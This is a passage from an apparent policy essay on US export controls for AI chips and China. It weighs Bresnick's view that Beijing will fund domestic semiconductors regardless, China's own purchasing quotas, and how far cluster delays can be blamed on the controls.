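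Bresnick (2026) makes a similar reply about AI chips in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. China's leaders identified reliance on foreign semiconductors as a weakness more than a decade ago and have since spent tens of billions of dollars on domestic ones. He expects them to continue whether or not Washington relaxes its rules. He seems right about the government's intentions, but companies may still respond to the controls. Alibaba and Moonshot have more reason to train on Chinese chips when they cannot rent Nvidia's, and their orders would give chip makers money and practical experience.

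Part of China's chip shortage comes from its own government's purchasing restrictions. Bresnick reports that Beijing told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. The 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong would supply about as much computing power as 600,000 H100s, or two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The government may have restricted purchases because it feared future American restrictions.

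Finally, large computing projects run late even without export controls. American data centres face slow permits and growing local opposition, and Lablup's all-Nvidia cluster was delayed by a badly matched storage system. If Chinese clusters were typically six months late and similar American ones four, the controls and all other differences between the two countries would account for only two months. No published study makes that comparison. Without it, a documented delay at a Chinese site gives only an upper limit on the delay that export controls could have added, and mismatch would account for only part of that added delay.
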